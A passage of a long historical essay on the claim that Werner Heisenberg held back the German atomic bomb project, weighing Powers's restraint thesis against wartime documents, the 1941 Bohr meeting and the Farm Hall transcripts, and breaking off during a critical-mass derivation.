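# Did Heisenberg hold back the Nazi atomic bomb? The claim and its use as a precedent for AI insiders

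## The German uranium project and the origin of the restraint claim

Werner Heisenberg (1901–1976) was a German theoretical physicist who helped found quantum mechanics and was the most famous scientist in Germany's wartime uranium research. Germany finished the Second World War with no atomic bomb and no working reactor. The restraint claim is that this was partly because Heisenberg or his colleagues knowingly kept the country from building the weapon. The journalist Thomas Powers argued for it at length in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), but most historians and physicists who have studied the wartime papers reject it or heavily qualify it. People also cite the story as a precedent in arguments over whether people inside AI companies can hold back dangerous work.

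### Reactors, bombs and bomb material

In December 1938 two Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei can split when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

A reactor holds the chain reaction steady and gives off heat. It can run on natural uranium if a moderator, such as heavy water or graphite, slows the neutrons. A bomb needs the reaction to run away before the material blows apart, which requires fast neutrons in a nearly pure lump of fissile material. The lump must exceed the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions.

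An atomic bomb can be made with either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and engineers have to separate it from the almost identical uranium-238 in a long series of small steps called enrichment. Plutonium, or element 94, forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and chemists can then extract it from the used fuel. A reactor is therefore also a first step toward a bomb, so German physicists' statements after 1945 that they had only been working on a reactor do not rule out a weapons purpose.

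### The project from 1939 to 1945

In April 1939 physicists in Göttingen alerted the Ministry of Education to the possible uses of fission. Abraham Esau, who ran physics at the ministry's Reich Research Council, gathered a small group of scientists, who came to call themselves the Uranverein, or Uranium Club. The same month Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, and a colleague wrote to the army about nuclear explosives. Harteck later explained, "The War Office had the money and so we went to them" (quoted in Kant 2002, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*).

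When war broke out in September, Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, pushed the council aside. It put one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge of the Uranium Club, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, and called up scientists. Heisenberg attended his first meeting on 26 September. His job was to work on the theory of a "uranium machine", meaning a reactor.

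Heisenberg never ran the project. He kept his chair in Leipzig and advised the Berlin institute, where Diebner was the administrative head. Minutes from July 1941 place the main scientific direction of that institute with Hahn and Heisenberg, but the institute was only one group among several. Kant counts some seventy to a hundred scientists in all, scattered over universities and institutes whose leaders often disliked one another. The historian Mark Walker writes in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) that both Heisenberg and his critics exaggerated his importance after the war. The restraint claim depends on that exaggeration, since it requires that one man or one small circle controlled the project.

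Heisenberg was also open about the military possibility. In his first secret report, dated 6 December 1939, he told the army that natural uranium with a moderator could yield energy, and that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives several powers of ten stronger than any yet known. In July 1940 his close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed to a second route, through new elements bred in a reactor. In February 1942 Heisenberg lectured to political leaders on uranium-235 and element 94 as explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect", as Walker recounts in an overview for the Deutsches Museum. He did not promise a bomb in time for the war, but he argued that Germany had to continue its research because the Americans were probably working on one.

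By then the army was withdrawing from the project. The invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, and an order went out in December 1941 to stop research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. A long report to Army Ordnance, probably by Diebner and younger project scientists, still recommended expanding the work to an industrial scale. Army Ordnance refused. Walker attributes the refusal to the urgent military situation, competing demands on resources and a shortage of critical materials, especially moderators.

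Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, think less of what the army was giving up. The report's introduction and conclusion praise element 94 as an explosive, but its technical chapters, which draw on 140 secret papers, show that nobody had done anything about it since 1940. The paper blames much of this on the office's leadership. Karl Becker, a trained chemist who had brought the Uranium Club under the army, killed himself in April 1940, and his successor, Emil Leeb, was a career soldier with no ties to science.

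The date of the decision against pursuing a bomb matters for the restraint claim. In June 1942 Heisenberg and others briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Heisenberg's post-war article implied that Speer then limited the project to a peaceful reactor. According to Walker, Army Ordnance had made the decision alone more than half a year earlier. Kant places the definitive decisions after the June conference, though he too says the army's leaders had already ended their commitment. On either dating, Speer could have revived a bomb effort in June that the army had turned down, but he funded a small reactor instead.

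The Reich Research Council took the project back, first under Esau and later under the Munich physicist Walther Gerlach. Heisenberg became director at the Berlin institute in July 1942. The Germans were not yet far behind scientifically. In spring 1942 the Leipzig group measured a net gain of neutrons in a model reactor, about a month before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did. Fermi had a self-sustaining reactor by December, but Heisenberg's group was short of uranium and heavy water, and the war drove it out of Berlin. It ran its last experiment in early 1945 in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in south-west Germany, and came close to a self-sustaining reaction but did not reach one. In April an American intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, captured the leading scientists. Ten of them spent the second half of the year at Farm Hall, an English country house with microphones in the walls.

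Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole German project, against 2 billion dollars for the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the German project cost 4 million dollars, one five-hundredth of the American figure. Adjusting for the smaller German economy narrows the ratio to roughly one in two hundred. The electricity bill of a single enrichment plant in Tennessee was nearly 8 million dollars, almost twice the estimated German total. Yet Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, so poverty alone does not explain the small uranium budget. The budget also depended on whether anyone decided that uranium was worth the money, and the restraint claim is about that decision.

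### How the claim grew

The public argument began with an accusation of incompetence in Samuel Goudsmit's book *Alsos* (1947). Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist whose parents the Nazis had murdered at Auschwitz, was the scientific head of the Alsos mission and had known Heisenberg before the war. He argued that German science had failed where the Allies succeeded because dictatorship had ruined it through complacency, political meddling and hero worship. He wrote that the Germans had wanted a bomb and had worked on a reactor only because "they failed to understand the difference between the machine and the bomb".

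Much of this was wrong. Walker traces part of the error to a second-hand report that a German institute had put the minimum mass of a bomb at eight tons, a figure that was probably for a reactor. Heisenberg wrote to Goudsmit to correct him, and Goudsmit conceded in 1948 that the Germans had known about plutonium. The correspondence seems to have hardened both men's positions. Goudsmit had attacked Heisenberg both as a physicist and as a citizen, and Heisenberg devoted much of his reply to defending the physics.

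Heisenberg had by then published his own account, in German in 1946 and in English as *Research in Germany on the Technical Application of Atomic Energy* (1947). He gave mostly practical reasons for the lack of a German bomb. Until 1942 the authorities expected a short war and had no interest in weapons that were years away, and after that a bomb could not have been ready in time. Walker considers that summary excellent. At the end of the article, however, Heisenberg wrote that the physicists had striven from the beginning to keep control of the project and had used their influence as experts to steer it away from weapons. Walker compared the printed text with a surviving draft and found that one passage had become vaguer. In the draft, Heisenberg stated outright that a reactor could produce nuclear explosives. In the published version, he presented this only as more probable and added that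 nobody had discussed the "practical execution", so a reader could suppose that the silence was deliberate.

Robert Jungk, a journalist who had interviewed Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, turned that hint into a story. His bestseller *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* appeared in German in 1956, and Muggenthaler (2002), in *Total formal*, quotes its central contrast: physicists in a "sabre-rattling dictatorship" had followed their conscience. The comparison was unfavourable to the Allied physicists, who built the bomb and saw it used. Schauer (2008), in *Das Treffen zwischen Niels Bohr und Werner Heisenberg in Kopenhagen 1941*, a thesis on how historians have handled the affair, credits Jungk with bringing the subject to the general public. In 1957 eighteen West German scientists, including Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons for their new state, and Walker observes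 that the refusal and the book each made the other more believable.

*Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk* records Heisenberg's mixed reaction to the book. In November 1956 he praised it and sent corrections, including one to a passage on active resistance to Hitler. He wrote that only people who appear to go along with a dictatorship can resist it, but he did not want Jungk to think that he was describing himself. He added that he had always felt ashamed before the men of the July 1944 plot against Hitler, some of whom were his friends.

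In his second letter, of January 1957, Heisenberg claimed more. He reasoned that the physicists would have had nothing to decide if a bomb had been impossible, and could not have prevented one if it had been easy. Because a bomb was possible but enormously laborious, he argued, an expert could honestly tell the government either that bombs would probably come too late for the war or that with every conceivable effort they might just come in time. He concluded that this gave the physicists "a decisive amount of influence over the subsequent events". He thus claimed influence for them without making them saboteurs or liars, and did not quite say that they used it.

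Jungk printed an extract from Heisenberg's correspondence in later editions of his book. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, complains that the Danish edition kept the extract's praise but dropped its criticism and its disclaimer about resistance. Readers thought Jungk was speaking for Heisenberg, and among them was Niels Bohr, the old mentor Heisenberg had visited in occupied Copenhagen in 1941. Bohr drafted a reply but never sent it. According to the Niels Bohr Archive, the draft stayed in his copy of the Danish edition until some years after his death.

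Gottstein worked under Heisenberg for two decades and writes to defend him, yet he keeps little of Jungk's story. In his account, the government abandoned the bomb because it looked too slow and too expensive to build. Moral scruples and sabotage played no part, and Heisenberg was relieved to escape a terrible choice. Gottstein also says that Heisenberg never claimed to be a resistance hero who had sabotaged the weapon.

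That is fair but incomplete, because Heisenberg sometimes claimed more than relief. In August 1967 he told Ermenc, in *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, about the meeting with Speer, where the physicists had asked for so little money that the officials lost interest. Heisenberg called this "a very clear intention of ours" and said they wanted enough for a reactor but were afraid that someone would order a bomb. He added, "I wouldn't like to idealize this", and said they had also feared for their own safety if thousands of people worked for years and produced nothing. This is the strongest of these statements from Heisenberg himself, and he made it twenty-five years after the meeting. Even here he describes avoiding an order that he thought the country could not carry out during the war, whereas the physicists in Jungk's account withhold a weapon that they could have built.

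Jungk withdrew his version in a foreword to the 1990 German edition of Walker's first book on the project. He regretted having spread the "myth of passive resistance by the most important German physicists" (quoted in Giberson's *Mr. Uncertainty*) and explained that his esteem for such impressive men had blinded him. Powers revived the claim three years later.

### Intention, knowledge and effect

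In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker lists the questions that the Farm Hall recordings left open, including whether the Germans knew how to build a bomb, whether they could have built one and whether they tried. The claim that Heisenberg denied Hitler the bomb depends on a particular answer to each.

Whether Heisenberg intended to hold back the bomb depends on what he wanted and whether he acted on it. Most of his own statements support only the claim that he was glad a bomb was out of reach, not that he worked to keep it there.

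Heisenberg also could not have withheld knowledge he did not have. Popp and colleagues find that no one in Germany produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which two refugee physicists wrote in Britain in a few days in 1940. That paper was the first to give a government a sound physical basis for deciding on a bomb project. Heisenberg's beliefs about feasibility matter too. Walker asks why the physicists would have gone to the trouble of preventing a bomb if they were sure it could not be ready before the war ended.

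The counterfactual effect of Heisenberg's conduct is the difference it made to the outcome. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb whatever anyone did. A few plutonium bombs might have been possible, with a very low chance of success, if a large, coordinated effort had begun by about the middle of 1940. If they are right, the modest request to Speer in June 1942 came two years too late to affect the outcome. Nobody had worked out earlier how a bomb would function, and that omission could have mattered, but its effect would have been the same whether the reason was conscience, caution or lack of interest.

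## The case that Heisenberg held the project back

The German army took up fission research in September 1939, two years before the American government showed serious interest, and dropped it by early 1942. The reasons for such a large official reversal are usually well documented, but Powers wrote in The New York Review of Books in February 2001 that he knew of only one clear statement of them, in Albert Speer's memoirs. Speer recalled Heisenberg convincing him that a bomb was too big, too expensive and too uncertain for Germany in wartime. Powers could identify no other internal critic of the bomb, so he looked for the explanation in Heisenberg's motives. But Walker's account of the stalled Russian campaign and the scarce materials explains much of the army's decision, which makes the reversal less puzzling than Powers suggests.

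In his book, Powers argued that Heisenberg did more than stand aside and let the project die: "He killed it." That could mean that Heisenberg sabotaged the project by giving officials figures or designs he knew to be wrong. It could also mean that he discouraged them by telling the truth but choosing to dwell on the obstacles. Or he may merely have lacked zeal, doing the work the army asked for and never pushing for more.

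Powers has argued for both sabotage and discouragement. In May 2002 he wrote in The New York Review of Books that Heisenberg "ran the program down a blind alley". The main evidence for deception concerns the critical mass. Powers believes Heisenberg worked out early that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium-235, but later told officials who wanted a bomb that it needed tons. In a milder version of the argument, published in the same magazine in October 2000 as a reply, he wrote that Heisenberg found "a way to say no" by stressing the expense and the difficulty. Powers thought this mattered a great deal because, if Heisenberg found an effective way to refuse a bomb, the scientists who built one had a choice too, and so have something to explain.

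Hardly anyone disputes the lack of zeal. Michael Frayn, a playwright who admires Powers's book, wrote in The New York Review of Books in March 2002 that he accepted this part of its thesis but had never accepted that Heisenberg was "cooking up" a false result. He added that Gerald Holton, a Harvard physicist and historian who has criticized Powers, also accepts that the Germans lacked the Allies' zeal.

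Reviewers divided along similar lines. In 1947 Heisenberg told the molecular biologist Max Perutz that he had never wanted to build a bomb for Hitler, and Perutz believed him until he read Goudsmit. In *War on Heisenberg* (1993), Perutz thought Powers's documents refuted Goudsmit and confirmed that the Germans had wanted a reactor, not a bomb. But he also concluded from Farm Hall that Heisenberg had thought a bomb impracticable, which is a much weaker claim than that he killed the project. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose rejected the whole thesis. In his letter of October 2000 he argued that Heisenberg had badly overestimated both the uranium-235 a bomb needed and the time it would take to make plutonium, and he called it "ridiculous" to bring morality into the matter.

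### Messages from inside Germany

The strongest documents for Powers date from the war, so they cannot be excuses invented after Hiroshima. In April 1941 Fritz Reiche, a German Jewish physicist, reached the United States with a message from Fritz Houtermans, a physicist in Manfred von Ardenne's private laboratory in Berlin. A handwritten note relayed the message to American officials. According to the note, many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg's direction, but Heisenberg himself "tries to delay the work as much as possible" because he feared "the catastrophic results of a success". The note also included a warning that Heisenberg could not avoid carrying out his orders, and an appeal to the Americans to hurry.

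Powers complains that Heisenberg's critics avoid this message, and he is right that they should answer it. The obvious answer is that it is hearsay about Heisenberg's motives. Houtermans worked outside the Uranium Club, and the message reached the officials only through Reiche and the writer of the note. It doesn't identify any act of delay, and when it came, the project consisted of reports and small experiments, so there was not much to delay.

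Houtermans was also guarded with Heisenberg. *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024) includes Dilworth's account of a conversation in which Houtermans explained his wartime work. In 1941 he wrote a paper for Ardenne on the possibility of a chain reaction. He discussed it with two friends in the uranium project, Hans Suess and Hans Jensen, but did not tell Heisenberg, also a friend, what was in it. Houtermans may have learned of Heisenberg's fears from Heisenberg himself, heard about them from Suess and Jensen, or guessed. According to Dilworth, by the autumn he thought there was no danger that anyone would use the research in the war, which seems inconsistent with the warning he had sent to America in the spring.

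Powers cites two other reports, and both are weaker. In the summer of 1939 Paul Rosbaud, a German who spied for the British, told a scientist in London that German physicists had "refused to cooperate" on a bomb. Heisenberg had not yet joined the Uranium Club, and Harteck had already offered his services to the army. In May 1943 another German informant, Erwin Respondek, told an American consular official that the Kaiser Wilhelm group in Berlin had "purposely raised 'difficulties'" to slow the work. This report does concern the right institute, but it reached the Americans more than a year after the army had withdrawn from the project. Powers concedes that all three informants might have been misled.

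### The meeting with Speer

Powers gives more weight to what Heisenberg did in Berlin than to what other people reported about his feelings. On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg and other scientists met Speer at the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's Harnack House. Powers wrote in The New York Review of Books in May 2000 that generals had pressed Speer to take atomic bombs seriously, but that Heisenberg stressed the difficulties and unknowns, asked for only modest sums for reactor research, and left Speer convinced that no bomb could be ready before the war ended. Speer recalled in his memoirs that the physicists asked for so little that he offered them more. Powers adds that nobody has found a document, memoir or anecdote in which Heisenberg urges officials to build a bomb.

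Heisenberg may simply have given Speer his real opinion, and that opinion may have been sound. Even the Americans, who had far more money and whose factories were not being bombed, had no weapon until after Germany surrendered. Heisenberg also told Ermenc that he had feared for his own safety, which gave him a selfish reason to ask for little. A scientist who thought a wartime bomb impossible would not have lobbied for one, whatever he felt about Hitler, so the lack of anecdotes about Heisenberg doing so is weak evidence for Powers's case.

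One exchange at the meeting counts against outright sabotage. Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a city, and Heisenberg later wrote that he had answered "about the size of a pineapple", meaning the explosive core. Powers uses the answer to show that Heisenberg knew roughly how much material a bomb needed. If he did know, he gave a true and tempting answer to one of the most powerful men in German armaments, at the meeting where he was supposedly talking the government out of a bomb, when a saboteur would have said that it needed tons of material. Heisenberg could still have discouraged the project by admitting that the core was small but insisting that Germany had no practical way to make it.

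### The Copenhagen cyclotron

A cyclotron accelerates charged particles along a spiral path. It cannot make enough material for a bomb, but physicists could use one to produce and study traces of the new elements beyond uranium. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1992 that the Germans understood this and had a group at the cyclotron in Paris. The group achieved little because the French director belonged to the Resistance and the German physicist in charge, Wolfgang Gentner, protected him.

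Bohr's institute in Copenhagen had a cyclotron too. Bohr fled Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and in December German military police occupied the institute. The authorities considered shipping its equipment to Germany. Heisenberg came to inspect the institute in January 1944 and argued against moving the equipment. The Germans then handed the institute back to the Danes with the cyclotron still in it.

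Heisenberg's defenders can fairly call this obstruction. But anyone might do the same for the institute where he had spent the best years of his youth, and there was a good practical argument against taking apart a delicate machine and rebuilding it under Allied bombing. The army had given up on a bomb two years earlier and nobody was building one, so Heisenberg could not have been holding one back. The episode does show that he was willing to use his standing to protect Danish colleagues.

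### The visit to Bohr in September 1941

Heisenberg's visit to Bohr has drawn far more argument than any of this. He arrived in Copenhagen on Monday 15 September 1941 and left the following Sunday. Germany had occupied Denmark for seventeen months, its army was approaching Moscow, and the United States was still neutral. To get permission to travel, Heisenberg had agreed to lecture at the German Scientific Institute, a propaganda outpost that Bohr and his colleagues boycotted. Weizsäcker, whose father was state secretary at the German foreign ministry, came with him. In the 1920s Bohr had treated Heisenberg almost as a son, but Bohr was half-Jewish and now lived under German occupation.

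The earliest record is a letter that Heisenberg wrote to his wife during that week, which The New York Review of Books printed in August 2003 with a commentary by Powers. Heisenberg described at least three evenings at Bohr's home. On the second, it became his "assigned part to defend our system". The Danes' hatred and fear amazed him, since he thought they were "living totally unrestricted". On the last evening, Bohr read aloud and Heisenberg played a Mozart sonata. The letter does not mention bombs, but Heisenberg promised to tell his wife everything once he was home.

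Heisenberg gave Jungk his version of the critical talk with Bohr in January 1957. He remembered speaking in allusions on an evening walk because he believed German agents were watching Bohr. He asked whether physicists were right to work on uranium in wartime. Bohr asked whether fission could really make a weapon, and Heisenberg answered that it could in principle, but only with an enormous technical effort that one could hope nobody would manage in this war. In Heisenberg's telling, Bohr was so shocked that he took this to mean Germany had made great progress. Heisenberg then asked whether all physicists might agree not to attempt atomic bombs, and Bohr thought the idea was hopeless. Heisenberg warned Jungk that his memory might deceive him, and he did get the month wrong.

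Heisenberg also raised the most damaging objection to his own proposal: a pact among physicists to hold back would have helped Germany, because America had far better prospects of building a bomb. He called the proposal "indirectly, if one wants to exaggerate the point, a proposition in favor of Hitler". So even if his account is entirely accurate, his appeal to conscience would also have protected Germany, and Bohr had reason to distrust it.

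Bohr's version became public much later, in large part because of Frayn's play *Copenhagen*. The play opened in London in 1998 and in New York in 2000, and brought the dispute to a large audience beyond historians. At a New York symposium on the play, Holton revealed that he had seen an unsent letter from Bohr to Heisenberg. Bohr's family had planned to keep the papers closed until 2012, but in February 2002 they released eleven documents, ten of them Bohr's own drafts and notes.

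Rollins College's *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956* reproduces the best-known draft of Bohr's letter in English. Bohr wrote that he was "greatly amazed to see how much your memory has deceived you". He remembered Heisenberg and Weizsäcker saying they were firmly convinced Germany would win, and calling it foolish of the Danes to hold back from German offers of cooperation. Heisenberg had spoken vaguely in Bohr's room at the institute, but in a way that left Bohr with the "firm impression" that Germany was doing everything it could, under Heisenberg's leadership, to develop atomic weapons. Bohr denied that the idea of a bomb had shocked him, since he had lectured on it in Birmingham in 1939. He wrote that if he had looked shocked, it was because he had learned that Germany was racing to be first.

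In later drafts Bohr added that Heisenberg had given "no hint" of any effort by German physicists to prevent such a weapon. According to Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002), he also recalled Heisenberg saying that atomic weapons might decide a long war and that this would be very fortunate for German science after the victory. Yet Bohr did not think the visit was hostile. He had always believed that the two Germans came partly to make sure he and his colleagues were safe and to help them.

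These accounts overlap more than Bohr's tone suggests. Both men agreed that Heisenberg brought up atomic weapons, that Bohr was disturbed, and that Bohr left believing Germany had a serious programme. They disagreed about where they had talked and what had disturbed Bohr. They also disagreed about Heisenberg's attitude, which is what matters for the restraint claim. Heisenberg remembered voicing a moral doubt, but Bohr remembered none.

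Neither man's memory of the meeting is reliable. In the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*, the archive's director, Finn Aaserud, urged caution because Bohr wrote all the drafts at least sixteen years later and he too repeatedly misdated the meeting. Bohr also simplified when he claimed that the bomb was no surprise. Frayn points out that Bohr had thought a bomb practically impossible until the meeting, and that a colleague recalled him reworking his calculations after Heisenberg left.

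Critics of the restraint claim took the drafts as a refutation. David Cassidy, one of Heisenberg's biographers, concluded that Heisenberg had been working as hard as he could on fission, including a bomb. Powers replied that the drafts recorded Bohr's sense of the conversation and added nothing new about what Heisenberg was doing in Germany. This is reasonable, since a man who was secretly slowing a weapons project might well have kept it from Bohr. Frayn adds that Bohr's "no hint" answers a claim Heisenberg never made, because Heisenberg did not say in either of his main accounts that he had told Bohr the Germans were holding back. But this also weakens Powers's case, because the meeting is poor evidence of restraint if Heisenberg did not even claim to have told Bohr about it.

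People have explained the trip in many ways. Rose called it an intelligence foray to find out how far the Allies had got. Powers answers that nobody has shown any intelligence service authorised the trip or received a report on it, and that telling Bohr about a secret weapons programme was a serious breach of security. Heisenberg's wife believed he wanted to signal that Germany neither would nor could build a bomb, in the hope that the Americans would give up theirs. According to Dilworth, Houtermans had asked Weizsäcker to explain the whole project to Bohr and obtain "absolution" for the physicists who worked on it. Several of these explanations could be true together. Frayn thinks Heisenberg would have been "insanely incurious" not to look for hints of an Allied bomb, even if his main purpose was to raise a moral question.

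If Heisenberg meant his 1941 visit to Bohr to calm fears of a German bomb, he failed. Bohr carried his alarm to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, where the leading physicists met on 31 December 1943 to discuss a sketch that Bohr feared might show a German weapon. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller saw at once that it showed a reactor. Powers believes that Heisenberg had drawn it for Bohr during the visit, partly to explain how a reactor could produce plutonium, but Bohr's son Aage insisted that Heisenberg had drawn no such sketch. Bernstein argued in The New York Review of Books in 2003 that Heisenberg cannot have told Bohr about plutonium, because Bohr still did not know of its role when he left Denmark in 1943. That would mean that any warning Heisenberg gave left out the discovery that had made a German bomb more plausible.

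### Honest pessimism or deliberate discouragement

In 2001, Powers himself raised the central difficulty, which is whether Heisenberg was saving Germany from wasted effort or trying to hinder the weapon when he told officials that a bomb was too hard. If he sincerely thought a bomb could not be ready in time, he would have told Speer that it was years away, asked for a small reactor budget and never lobbied for more. He would have done the same if he dreaded a Nazi bomb and wanted to prevent one. Most of his conduct is about equally likely under both explanations, so it does little to favour either. Powers reads it as an attempt to discourage the project because he already doubts that so great a physicist was simply pessimistic or wrong.

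To distinguish deliberate deception from honest pessimism, a historian would need to show whether Heisenberg believed what he told officials. This is why so much of the dispute is about what he thought the critical mass was. There is also at least one private statement from the time. On 1 October 1941, ten days after leaving Copenhagen, Heisenberg wrote to a friend that it was *Phantasterei*, imagination run wild, to think of using atomic energy for large-scale destruction, though he did not rule it out for the distant future. The letter, which Gottstein cites, is evidence that his pessimism was honest, since he had no obvious reason to mislead a friend. It is not conclusive, because he knew that censors might read his mail.

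Gottstein bases his defence of Heisenberg on that sort of pessimism. In his account, Heisenberg's honest estimate meant he did not have to choose between building a weapon for Hitler and risking his life by refusing. Gottstein also thinks Heisenberg never tried to work out the critical mass precisely, and cites Bethe's suggestion that he may not have wanted to know. If so, conscience would partly explain his lack of zeal, without his having lied or sabotaged the project.

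This version fits the evidence better than Powers's because it assumes much less. It is even consistent with Heisenberg's talk of a German victory. Gottstein writes that by September 1941 many Germans who disliked the Nazis expected Germany to win, feared a Soviet occupation more, and hoped that the army would remove Hitler afterwards. But Heisenberg's relief is hard to document, because much of the testimony to it comes from him after the war or from people close to him, and Gottstein did not ask him about Copenhagen until 1969. If Heisenberg gave an honest estimate and was pleased with the answer, he deserves no credit for the outcome, since an enthusiastic Nazi with the same estimate would have told Speer much the same thing.

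## The case against: what the physicists knew and tried

It is hard to tell from wartime papers alone whether Heisenberg believed his own pessimism in 1942, so both sides have looked to what he said three years later. From 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946 the British held him at Farm Hall with nine other Germans and listened through hidden microphones. The group included Hahn, Weizsäcker, Harteck, Gerlach and Diebner. Three younger men, Karl Wirtz, Erich Bagge and Horst Korsching, had worked on separating isotopes, and Wirtz was also an expert on heavy water. The tenth, the physicist Max von Laue, had done no fission research.

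The Farm Hall transcripts are a more limited source than their fame suggests. Ryan Dahn explains in *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) that the listeners recorded on shellac discs, transcribed what they thought important and then reused the discs. They mostly wanted to learn what the Germans knew about building a bomb, and only summarised many other conversations. Except for a few passages in German, only the English translation survives. Readers therefore cannot hear a speaker's tone or, in most passages, check the translation of a delicate phrase.

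The transcripts preserve what the ten men said to one another before they had time to agree on a story. The men probably spoke freely. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) quotes a July exchange in which Diebner wondered aloud whether there were microphones. Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned to know "the real Gestapo methods".

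### Hiroshima and the Lesart

Shortly before dinner on 6 August 1945, the British officer in charge, Major T. H. Rittner, told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. At dinner Heisenberg refused to believe the news and suggested that "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. The physicists had thought they were ahead of the Allies and accepted that the bomb was real only after the BBC's nine o'clock bulletin.

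They began at once to argue about why Germany had no bomb. German History in Documents and Images has the official English text, *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men in the spring of 1942. Weizsäcker thought the real reason was that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn replied, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Hahn had as much to gain from a flattering explanation as anyone in the room, so his disbelief is some evidence against Weizsäcker's account.

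Weizsäcker himself also gave other explanations. At dinner he had said that at their rate of progress they would not have succeeded during the war. After midnight he said that even the scientists had thought a bomb impossible. Bagge told him this was untrue and reminded him of a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939, where someone had asked whether they ought to do such a thing and the physicist Walther Bothe had replied, "Gentlemen, it must be done." Weizsäcker answered that half the people there had been against it. Harteck said that a third of those who understood the subject had opposed it. On another occasion Bagge called it "absurd" for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted the project to succeed, and added, "That may be so in his case, but not for all of us."

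Heisenberg's own remarks are the best evidence in the transcripts for the restraint claim. He told the group that he had been sure of a reactor but had never thought they would make a bomb, and that "at the bottom of my heart I was really glad". Later, according to Rittner's summary, he told Hahn in private that he thought they might have succeeded if they had cared only about a victory for Hitler, "whereas in fact they did not want him to win". The first remark fits Gottstein's picture of a relieved pessimist. In the second, Heisenberg claimed that a lack of will had affected the result, but he said this after Germany had lost, and Rittner's summary mentions nothing that anyone did to slow the work.

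The physicists also had to think about what to say in public. Gerlach, who went to his room and sobbed, expected people in Germany to accuse them of sabotage, but he warned Hahn not to admit in front of the English that they should have done more. By the next day Weizsäcker had an account with wider appeal. He told Laue that history would record the peaceful development of a "workable engine", meaning a reactor, under Hitler, while the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war". On 8 August the group settled on a memorandum that claimed much less, stating that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany.

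Laue later called this account the Lesart. In a 1959 letter, which Bernstein and Cassidy reprint in part in *Bomb Apologetics*, he recalled that it took shape during conversations at the table, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. He added, "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view." Helmut Rechenberg, a former student of Heisenberg's, objected in Times Higher Education's *Cold comfort farm* (1996) that Bernstein should have used the letter Laue wrote to his son at the time instead of a fourteen-year-old memory. That is a fair complaint, since Weizsäcker did appeal to principle on the first evening and Laue either missed it or forgot it. But the transcripts, which don't depend on Laue's memory, show the account growing from one day to the next.

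Bagge's diary is awkward for both sides. When he and Diebner published extracts in the 1950s, they edited them to suggest that the Germans had never thought seriously about building a bomb. In the original, Bagge complained that some of Germany's "best physicists" had done nothing to help isolate uranium-235. So at least one member of the Uranium Club wanted the bomb material and thought that better-known colleagues were not interested.

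### How Heisenberg arrived at tons

At dinner on 6 August, before the BBC bulletin, Heisenberg said he could not believe that the Americans had ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms would be enough and now said two tons. Heisenberg declined to commit himself and said it might take 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms. Late that night he told Hahn, "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could produce pure uranium-235.

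He then tried to work it out aloud. If each fission releases two neutrons that cause two more fissions, the number of neutrons doubles at every step. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. Heisenberg assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and then sets off in a random direction. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. The square root of 80 is about 9, so after 80 steps the neutron is typically about 54 centimetres from where it began. He concluded that the bomb had to be a ball with a radius of 54 centimetres, and he estimated that it would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that it would weigh 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry.

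Heisenberg's conceptual mistake matters more than his slip in arithmetic. He made the ball large enough to hold the whole chain of 80 steps, but a bomb can lose many of its neutrons and still explode. If each fission releases two neutrons, the reaction keeps growing as long as more than one of them, on average, splits another nucleus before escaping. At the critical size, the neutrons produced inside just make up for those lost through the surface, and the radius is roughly the distance a neutron travels between fissions.

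On 14 August Heisenberg gave the others a lecture in which he balanced neutron production against neutron escape and calculated a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres. A ball of uranium that size weighs about 19 kilograms, less than a six-hundredth of the weight of the ball he had described to Hahn eight days earlier.

He had possessed most of the mathematics since 1939. In his first report to the army he considered a sphere of uranium with a neutron source inside and a reflecting layer around it. He calculated how many neutrons would leave the sphere for each one the source emitted:

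neutrons out / neutrons in = 1 / cos(R/l)

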